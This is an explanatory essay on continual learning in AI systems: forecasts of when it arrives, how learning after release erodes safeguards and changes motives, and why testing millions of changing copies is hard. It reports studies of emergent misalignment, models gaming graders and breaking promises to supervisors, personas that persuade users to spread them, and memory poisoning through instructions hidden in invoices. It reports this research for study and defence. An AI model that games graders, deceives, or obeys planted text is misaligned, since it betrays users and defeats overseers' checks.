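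In early 2026 Amodei saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning within a year or two. That forecast is still open, since they have until early 2028. He also thought that pretraining, reinforcement learning and long contexts might be enough for his "country of geniuses in a data center". The results of 2026 partly support this second claim, since models with frozen weights learned unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. But a game that lasts a few minutes doesn't require months of learning on the job, so these results don't refute Patel's argument. In August he still maintained that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it can only pass text files from one session to the next.

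In October 2026 Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

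This is only a weak reason to suspect that the later dates for continual learning are too late and that Amodei's is a little too early. Benchmark scores and revenue were already rising, so forecasters mainly had to guess how fast they would keep rising. Continual learning has no comparable trend to extend, and researchers haven't agreed on a test that would show when someone has solved it. All the forecasts also covered the same short period of unusually fast progress, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction for the same reason.

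AI could also speed up research on continual learning. The *AI 2027* co-writer who replied to Patel gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, compared with Patel's 2032. The co-writer argued that once AI can program better than any person, research will move so fast that ideas that seem due in 2032 will arrive within months. Greenblatt likewise expects AI to automate AI research before it can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. If they are right, very advanced AI may come before continual learning and help to invent it.

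### How the date depends on the definition

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because they are often about different achievements. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, under which GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. They expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps, but think memory will need a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Khoja's forecast is for a public model scoring above 95%, which would require more than half the points for storage even with full marks for everything else.

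| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Khoja, October 2025 | A public model scores above 95% on the ten abilities | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | AI learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman | 5 to 20 years |
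| Hassabis, January 2026 | AI has every human cognitive ability, including the highest creativity | 5 to 10 years |
| Amodei, early 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | Even odds within one to three years, at least 95% within ten |
| Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, March 2026 | AI learns a broad range of things with full autonomy | Probably decades |

Adding a requirement to a definition of AGI can only delay the date when AI meets it. Suppose continual learning has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and all the other required abilities together have an 80% chance. A definition that leaves out continual learning then has an 80% chance of being met by that date. A definition that includes it has a 40% chance if the two chances are independent. If faster AI research would bring all the abilities sooner, the chances are not independent, and the figure could be as high as 50%.

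Lambert thinks AGI is already here. LeCun, by contrast, said at Davos that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. A product could start learning from its work well before it meets any of these definitions, as the Bosch maintenance models did.

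## How safeguards and motives change with further learning

When a product learns from its work, it gains skills, but its propensities, or what it tends to do, can change too. For example, it may become more or less likely to refuse dangerous requests or admit its mistakes. Propensities generalise much as skills do, since nearly all of a model's tasks use the same weights. Some cases are more serious than others. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a harmless one, in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" way of talking also made it mention goblins more often.

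### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on thousands of programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that it suggested a bored user try random expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code that the training data presented as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). So it seems to matter that the assistant was giving bad code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

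Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it wasn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the data would be more likely to miss them.

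Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four fields. The model became misaligned in many of the tests, even though a reward is only a number and contains far less information about how to behave than thousands of written answers. In its reasoning it sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy". Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on an idea of bad behaviour that the model already had.

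Ordinary data seems less dangerous than deliberately bad data. When the same team fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. An accounting assistant that learns from a few careless corrections is therefore unlikely to start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

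### Why bad behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many with a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and strengthened or weakened them to see which affected behaviour. Ten had a strong influence, particularly one they named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment, but it doesn't explain why bad advice about cars activates it.

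Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how similar 822 test questions were to the fine-tuning data, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The distance between a question and the data was:

distance = 1 − cos(q, c)

Here q is the list of numbers describing the model's activity on the question, and c is the average of such lists for the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

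After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data received more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. In the original models it was −0.07. The researchers grouped questions in sets of up to 20 and reported results for the best layer of each network, so predicting how harmful the answer to a single question will be is probably harder.

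The researchers also rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Training on the rewritten data produced about half as many misaligned answers on average. This is hard to explain if the model simply infers from harmful content that it should be evil. When the researchers instead prompted a model to act as an evil character, distance did not predict how harmful its answers were.

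The two explanations are partly compatible, since a shared feature could produce the harmful behaviour while similarity to the training data determines where it appears. But they differ on how general that mechanism is. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on insecure code. Li and colleagues found that, in one model, bad medical and bad financial advice caused similar internal changes (a cosine of 0.77), while bad medical advice and insecure code caused unrelated ones (−0.04).

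*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. The best-supported account is therefore that emergent misalignment is a form of ordinary generalisation, strongest on requests that the model represents as similar to its training data. If so, an assistant that learns bad behaviour from bookkeeping should show it more in financial advice than in poetry.

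### Which models are vulnerable

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the largest controlled comparison, with eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

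If a model deceived people in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A shift of 1 means the model misbehaved as often as possible after fine-tuning.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 |
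| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 |

Vulnerability was not clearly related to size, and the two newest models, at the bottom of the table, changed least. This is encouraging but might not reflect better safety training. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method (LoRA adapters) left an important part of most of its layers unchanged. Ministral's scores on ability tests also fell by almost seven percentage points, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

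The averages hide large differences. For example, Gemma-4-31B barely changed on most behaviours but became much more deceptive. The eight questions used in most earlier studies can miss such changes entirely. Averaged over all the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the new measure.

It is also unclear how easily developers can undo the damage. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment caused by training a model on insecure code when they fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated risky and safe financial advice in training and at first found even faster recovery, within 40 examples. The model then seemed to resist a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths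 similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested one model, so their result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' finding, but it shows that a quick recovery may come from a superficial feature of the data. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which some remedies only hid the misalignment until a particular context triggered it.

### Learning to please the grader

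A model can also learn a bad motive from tasks that seem harmless. In reinforcement learning, it may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader (the program or model that scores its attempts) rewards. These motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.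 Both copies then attempted a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A checkpoint from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so it usually kept its promise only when it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

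The researchers used documents because a model might recognise an instruction in its prompt as a test. They also repeated the comparison with harmless preferences about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more on average, while their response to other people's preferences changed little. The size of the trend varied a lot between tests. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the results describe what reinforcement learning can do and don't establish how the released o3 behaved.

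Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to exploit flawed tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

An Anthropic study from August 2026 suggests that this motive can stay confined to certain situations. According to Astral Codex Ten, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find, many of them impossible to complete honestly. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible. This fits the view of Li and colleagues that behaviour carries over to similar situations. But many jobs involve scores, targets and reviews, so an assistant might treat much of its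 work as a graded task.

### Why more varied training could make this worse

With enough variety, the models in the price-list experiment learned a general method instead of storing answers. Working out what the grader rewards is also a method that works on many tasks.

*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simplified mathematical model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely for this reason. Suppose, for example, that training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the strength of every strategy that earns a reward. Each kind of task has a trick that works only on that kind, with a starting strength of 1. Working out what the grader rewards earns a reward on every task, but this strategy starts at only 1/1,000.

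With one kind of task, both strategies double 20 times, so the trick remains a thousand times stronger. With two kinds, each trick gets only ten rounds and reaches 1,024, while the general strategy still gets all 20 and reaches about 1,050. With four kinds, each trick reaches just 32, far behind the general strategy. If the general strategy starts another hundred times weaker, it still trails with five kinds of task but leads with ten. *Physics of RL* likewise finds that enough variety can make up for a low starting probability.

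Real training is much more complicated than this calculation. The calculation explains why variety favours general strategies, but doing the job as intended is also a general strategy. Whether training produces reward-seeking or a real wish to do the job well depends on how likely each is at the start and how often the graders make mistakes. The o3 results are consistent with the prediction, but they come from a single run tracked over time, rather than from runs with different numbers of tasks.

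### Safety loss over repeated fine-tuning

Safeguards can also weaken even when the training data is good and the grader is fair. A model learns through training to refuse dangerous requests, so further training can make it forget. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this with the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. They first trained it to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that sounded alarming. They then fine-tuned it on one ordinary task and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Their best overall remedy was a form of replay that also penalised the model if its outputs on the earlier safety examples moved away from the original ones.

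| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With replay | Ordinary, 10% harmful data | With replay, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 2.3% |
| Judging film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 78.3% | 5.9% |
| Programming | 46.4% | 0.5% | 86.9% | 1.7% |

Training on school mathematics made the model comply with two thirds of harmful requests, although none of the problems were harmful. Replay with 250 safety examples prevented nearly all of this, but the model's mathematics score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Replay also made the model too cautious. After training on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% without replay. Elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to important weights, worked much less well and left compliance at 44.8% after the harmless mathematics training.

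This experiment covered only one new task, but a system that learns after release would go through many updates. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on five subjects, one after another, with 5,000 examples for each of the first four and a similar set for the last. They scored safety out of 100 by averaging measures of refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias.

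| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10% safety examples | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new subjects | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor starts by finding the directions in which changes to the trainable weights affect safety most. During training it removes the part of each update that points in those directions:

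g′ = g − V Vᵀ g

Here g is the proposed update and the columns of V are the safety directions. If there are two weights and only the first matters for safety, an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). SafeAnchor applies this rule less strictly in layers that matter less for safety. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety examples, tests the model after it trains on each subject, and retrains it briefly if it refuses noticeably fewer harmful requests.

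After three subjects, SafeAnchor had prevented about 87% of the loss, and the model scored almost as well on the new subjects as with ordinary fine-tuning (61.4 against 62.7). Most of the benefit came from restricting the updates. The order of the first three subjects made little difference.

Even so, the score fell by about two points per subject. If it kept falling at that rate, it would halve after about 23 updates, or in less than a month for a system that updates every night. This is not a forecast, because a nightly update would probably be much smaller than a course of 5,000 examples. But a remedy that looks excellent after one update may be inadequate after many.

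Mixing in safety examples helped less here than replay did in the experiment by Alssum and colleagues. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different safety measures and replay also held the model's outputs close to their earlier values. Both studies used small models from several years ago, and neither shows how quickly a 2026 frontier model would lose its safeguards.

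### Harmless use and deliberate poisoning

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish between drift from ordinary use and deliberate attempts to steer a system. As an example of drift, they imagine a medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. In their example of deliberate steering, an attacker sends innocent-looking requests for chemistry tuition, and each one makes the system slightly less cautious.

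In a rough comparison on Llama 2, harmless mathematics data alone raised compliance to 66.0%, and adding malicious examples raised it only to 76.7%. With film reviews, the malicious examples did nearly all the damage. An overseer who looked only for malicious examples would therefore miss most of the problem with mathematics. It would also be hard to guess in advance that mathematics data does so much more damage than film reviews.

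Poisoned training data may be harder to detect in a system that learns continually. Someone who fine-tunes a model through a company's service usually uploads a whole dataset, which the company can check before training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, points out that an attacker could instead show a continually learning system one example at a time, each of which might look harmless by itself.

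All of these experiments changed model weights. There is less evidence that stored notes alone make an agent less safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that long conversations can already wear down a model's safeguards. They consider the same failure plausible in systems with stored memory, but say existing tests for it are limited to specific domains. The inference is reasonable because stored notes enter the context window just as a conversation does.

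For instance, the office assistant might read in an invoice's small print that the head of accounts has approved this supplier and no further checks are necessary. If the assistant saves this as a rule, it could skip the checks on every later invoice from the supplier. Harmless use could have a similar result if a hurried clerk tells the assistant to stop asking for confirmation and it applies the instruction to payments as well as file names. In both cases, the weights and the original safety training are unchanged.

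### Three ways goals could change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* covers weaker safeguards and also describes three ways a system's goals might change after release. Some of these have much more evidence than others.

The best-supported account of how motives could change is that a system learns to want whatever its job rewards. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good behaviour, but at work the system learns from whatever tasks it receives. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. An accounting assistant that gets a reward whenever a clerk approves an entry might learn to make entries that merely look right. The experiments with o3 and Hacker Opus show that rewards can produce such motives, but developers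 ran that training in artificial environments. It is still an assumption that ordinary jobs would have the same effect.

A system might also change its goals by thinking about them. Richard Ngo uses the term value systematisation for the process in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, someone might start with ordinary moral beliefs and become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare. This can lead to admirable conclusions, such as concern for animals, but also to terrible ones.

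The essay gives several reasons to expect such reflection. A system's goals may conflict, as when being helpful would mean being less honest. It may face situations where nobody has said what they want. Developers may also encourage reflection. For example, Anthropic's published constitution for Claude says the company hopes Claude will endorse its values after careful thought. A change in beliefs could also prompt reflection, as when a system that cares about conscious beings becomes convinced that consciousness does not exist and has to decide what to care about instead.

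One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without questioning the goal. The essay replies that planning already involves asking whether smaller goals are worth pursuing, so an agent could apply the same habit to larger ones. This is possible, but it does not show that an agent would abandon its main goals. The argument has no direct experimental support yet, and the essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree. The possibility matters more for a learning system with memory, because such a system could save its conclusions.

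Finally, values could spread from one instance to another. There is some evidence that this can happen indirectly, through users. The essay cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopted in long conversations. These personas persuaded users to bring them back in other chats and to post text online that would help other people do the same. If instances shared a memory, values could spread between them without a human go-between.

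The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread this way because, unlike most other values, it gives an instance a reason to affect what later instances want. The process would resemble an epidemic. If each instance with a trait passes it on to an average of 1.1 others before losing it, 100 such instances become about 260 after ten rounds. If the average is 0.9, they fall to about 35. Deleting suspicious notes or sharing memory among fewer instances could therefore greatly reduce the spread, even without stopping every case. Nobody knows what the real average would be, and Lopez's examples don't show that values would spread through a shared memory in ordinary work.

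These processes could also reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its rewards, turn it into a general principle through reflection, and save that principle where other instances will read it. Each step is uncertain, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step.

### Whether good character can last

If bad behaviour generalises, good behaviour might too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and cheating. Training on health conversations alone improved results outside health, and training without health or science conversations improved health results. Later harmful fine-tuning also did less damage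 to these traits.

This is the best evidence that stronger character training could protect a system that keeps learning. Hacker Opus is also some evidence, since it kept its ordinary ethics outside graded tasks despite extensive training in cheating. But resisting one round of harmful fine-tuning is easier than resisting months of small changes, so developers might need to repeat the character training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests adding a little every day before the updated model goes back into use, which resembles the replay that worked for Llama 2.

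Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may respond to such training by learning what graders want in those situations, without changing its motives. It would then do well on tests of character but might behave differently when it believed that nobody was grading it. The improvement on 44 tests doesn't rule this out, because a model could recognise many of them as tests.

Another reply is to keep updates legible, meaning that people can read them (as with notes in plain language), and bounded, meaning that they can't take a system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. A firm could then notice a worrying new goal in a file and delete it, although an agent can also copy text more easily than weights. According to the essay, companies are likely to prefer such systems for most office work, partly because of the risks of the alternative.

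The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a system could not invent whole new fields of knowledge, each building on the last, if it could learn only within its context window. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but thinks they would at least need to keep changing their weights. If he is right about the weights, companies will have a reason to build systems with fewer limits on their learning, perhaps at first only for their own research.

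Learning after release could also make a system safer. When a frozen model misleads a user, the developer can change its instructions, but a deeper correction requires more training. A learning system could learn the correction the same day and apply it to similar cases. It would also remember more of what it had done, so it could explain its past actions better if it were honest. If its memory is readable, overseers can examine what it saved as well as what it told users. One reader of the essay suggested that what a system saves may reveal its values better than its answers do.

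The essay leaves open whether a system that learns skills well would learn good values equally well. Realignment experiments give some reason for hope, since a few hundred harmless examples removed severe misalignment in one model, but Rao and colleagues' result makes it uncertain how deep such corrections go. Much also depends on who does the correcting, because a clerk could use the same feedback button to teach the assistant either to report its own errors or to hide them.

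## How to evaluate a general system that keeps changing

Someone would have to test the assistant to find out which of these lessons it had learned. Testing a general system is hard even before it learns anything, because nobody can list everything people will use it for.

### Uses that nobody can list

With narrow AI, developers settle what counts as a right answer when they define the task. A spam filter, for example, is right if it sorts messages as the recipient would. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study that draws on policing, points out that general-purpose AI has no such fixed task. An AI office assistant may book an invoice and then draft a redundancy letter, and there is no predefined right answer to check the letter against. Even automatic checks can mislead. The study cites tests in which AI-written code passed its checks but was often still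 unfit for use.

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) gathered use cases from experts and concluded that a complete list would be extremely difficult to compile and keep up to date, because AI and its applications keep changing. Evaluators therefore test a sample of tasks and infer how the system will do on the rest.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 accounting questions correctly. If those questions are a random sample, its accuracy on the wider population is probably between 72% and 88%. But textbook questions are not a random sample of what clerks ask, and the estimate doesn't cover other tasks, such as writing redundancy letters.

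The same correct answers can also fit several descriptions of an ability. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a model that passes a legal test. The model may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions about a text it has been given. These descriptions imply different results when a lawyer asks it to find current case law, and more test questions of the same type can't show which is right. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented material) because of the tools' design, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

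Safety tests can also miss changes in a model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

### What a clean result rules out

Testers often find no cases of a rare failure. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 95% confidence, 300 tests without a failure therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1%, and 3,000 rule out a rate above about 0.1%.

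*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. The set is large enough to provide good evidence about harms that occur in 1% of answers. But if testers want to know whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A single harmful answer multiplies them by 1.54. One failure is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result for rare harms, but weaker for common ones.

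Kaur recommends testing more skilfully rather than using ever larger sets of prompts. Suppose a team's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If its attack on a model fails, that is as much evidence of safety as clean answers to about 4,400 ordinary prompts would be when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however often it succeeds.

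All these calculations assume that people will use the same system that the testers examined.

### How copies of one release diverge

In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, a learning system's internal state z changes after every turn. Their update rule can be written as:

next state = U(z, x, y, r)

Here x is the input, y is the system's output and r is the feedback the system receives. U is again the update procedure, which may be as simple as adding a line to a file.

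Suppose two firms install the same assistant on Monday. Both firms treat a €900 laptop as an expense, but each copy of the assistant books one as an asset. At one firm, a clerk corrects the entry, and that copy stores the rule. At the other, a clerk in a hurry approves the entry, and that copy stores a note that it was accepted. On Tuesday the first copy books the next laptop correctly. The second repeats its mistake, gets another approval and stores a second note in favour of the wrong treatment.

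The copies diverge because they work with different users, tasks and files, and because their own outputs affect what happens next. An agent also chooses some of its inputs, such as which document to open. Chance plays a part too.

Evaluators can't usefully compare the states themselves, which may contain billions of numbers and mean different things in different systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring a much shorter behavioural profile, b(s,t), of capabilities and propensities. Psychologists similarly describe people by their traits instead of their genes and life histories. An assistant's profile might record how accurately it books invoices, how often it asks before making a payment and how reliably it refuses harmful requests. The system's trajectory is the path of this profile over time.

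A profile leaves out the assistant's tools and permissions, as well as particular facts, such as a password it has stored. Two assistants with identical profiles can pose very different risks if only one can make payments.

### Testing a million copies

If a million users each have a copy that updates once a day, the copies pass through 365 million states a year. An evaluator could test a random sample each night. If every sampled copy is acceptable, the result limits how many unacceptable copies there could be.

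| Copies tested, all acceptable | Bad copies that could remain among a million (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 100 |
| 259,000 | About 10 |

If 3,000 copies are tested and none is bad, the upper limit on the share of bad copies is about 0.1%, or a thousand in a million. To lower that limit to ten, the evaluator would have to test more than a quarter of all the copies. The table also assumes that a test always detects a bad copy. If it does so only half the time, there could be about 2,000 bad copies even after 3,000 clean results.

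By the next evening every copy has changed, so the result no longer describes the copies in use. Repeating the test helps. If the evaluator draws a new sample of 3,000 every night for 30 nights and every copy passes, the average number of bad copies over the month was probably no more than about 33. But the upper limit for the final night is still about 1,000, because a problem could have started that day.

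Suppose testing one copy takes 500 questions, at one cent each. Testing 3,000 copies a night would cost $15,000, or about $5.5 million a year. Testing every copy every night would cost $1.8 billion a year. And 500 questions would probably miss a behaviour that appears in one in 10,000 requests.

Random sampling also requires access to the copies. An evaluator couldn't examine memories encrypted with a key that only the user holds, as Meta plans for one version of Muse. Sampling is a poor way to find deliberate misuse, since a sample of 3,000 would probably include none of a hundred users who had trained their assistants to help with cyberattacks.

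### What model cards and preference training take for granted

In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025, with new slides from February 2026), AI researcher Stephanie Chan examines two standard practices that assume a fixed model.

The first is the model card, a document that developers publish with a model and that Chan compares to a nutrition label. It reports benchmark scores and the results of red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Developers take these measurements at release, so they may no longer hold after the model changes. The card's description of the original training stays accurate, but it no longer covers everything the model has learned from.

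The second is preference training, in which developers use ratings from people or other AI models to teach a model how to behave. This stage is huge and expensive, and developers carry it out before release on the assumption that nothing will later undo its effects. Chan argues that they can't repeat it after every update.

That is true of the whole stage, but a developer may not need to repeat all of it. In the experiment by Alssum and colleagues, replaying 250 safety examples during an update prevented most of the damage to a small model's safeguards. The developer would still have to test the copies to know whether the replay had worked.

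Chan notes that the scale of the problem depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how much each update changes. One scenario in the talk gives every Fortune 500 company a model that updates every minute. Those 500 models would pass through about 263 million states a year.

Frequent testing could also spoil the tests, because a model repeatedly tested on the same questions may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Barez raises the same concern in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Evaluators can reduce the risk by testing a disposable copy with its learning switched off. But a developer that keeps only the updates that pass will still tend to select for whatever helps a model pass the tests.

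Chan suggests two methods that might still work: running classifiers while the system is in use, and metamorphic testing. The classifiers can include probes that read a model's internal activity, which perform about as well as classifiers built from language models and use far less compute. Metamorphic testing checks whether related inputs get consistent answers, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. An accounting assistant should treat a €900 laptop the same way whoever supplied it, whatever the firm's current threshold is. According to Chan, nobody had yet applied either method to continual learning, and the methods probably wouldn't be enough.

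### Letting a system learn before release

Since evaluators can't test every state, Pacchiardi and colleagues want them to map which profiles a system can reach and how likely it is to reach them through ordinary use or an attack. They also want evaluators to forecast where each copy in use is heading. The map helps most with harmless use that gradually goes wrong, while forecasts help most in catching an attacker who is steering a particular copy.

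To make the map, evaluators would let copies of the system learn in a sandbox (a controlled environment) for many sessions before release. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose its next task. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own judgement. The evaluators would pause learning at regular intervals to measure the profile. A test of the accounting assistant might put 200 copies through a simulated year, some with careful clerks, some with hurried ones, and some with a supplier who hides instructions in invoices.

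In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a rough, small-scale version of this. Their agents had fixed weights and stored lessons only from harmless tasks. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser. As a control, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length.

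| Model | Before learning | With stored lessons | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

There is direct evidence that stored notes can weaken safeguards, even when every note comes from harmless work. Researchers studied notes that described how to complete tasks but never when to refuse. In a simulated household, they repeated the safety test every 20 steps. Compliance with harmful requests rose early for all seven models and did not return to its starting level. A test at release would have missed this increase. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests more often.

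These models are old by December 2026 standards, and the tests covered only web and household tasks. *MemEvoBench* (2026) is broader, covering 36 types of risk in seven domains. It gives agents memories that mix correct and misleading notes. Its example of how a misleading note arises is a medical assistant storing one user's report that caffeine relieves headaches. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also compares models with and without memories that have gone wrong. A sandbox that covers the full range of a general system's work is still a proposal.

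Tests of learning often measure only skills. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier systems improve with experience and found that keeping earlier work in context beat dedicated memory systems. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a test showing growing capability is not evidence of safety unless it also measures safety.

Simulated users are another weak point in evaluation. Cursor, which makes programming tools, reports that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing systems over long interaction histories that include repetition, disagreement and breaks between sessions, but adds that simulated trust or distress can't establish what happens to real people.

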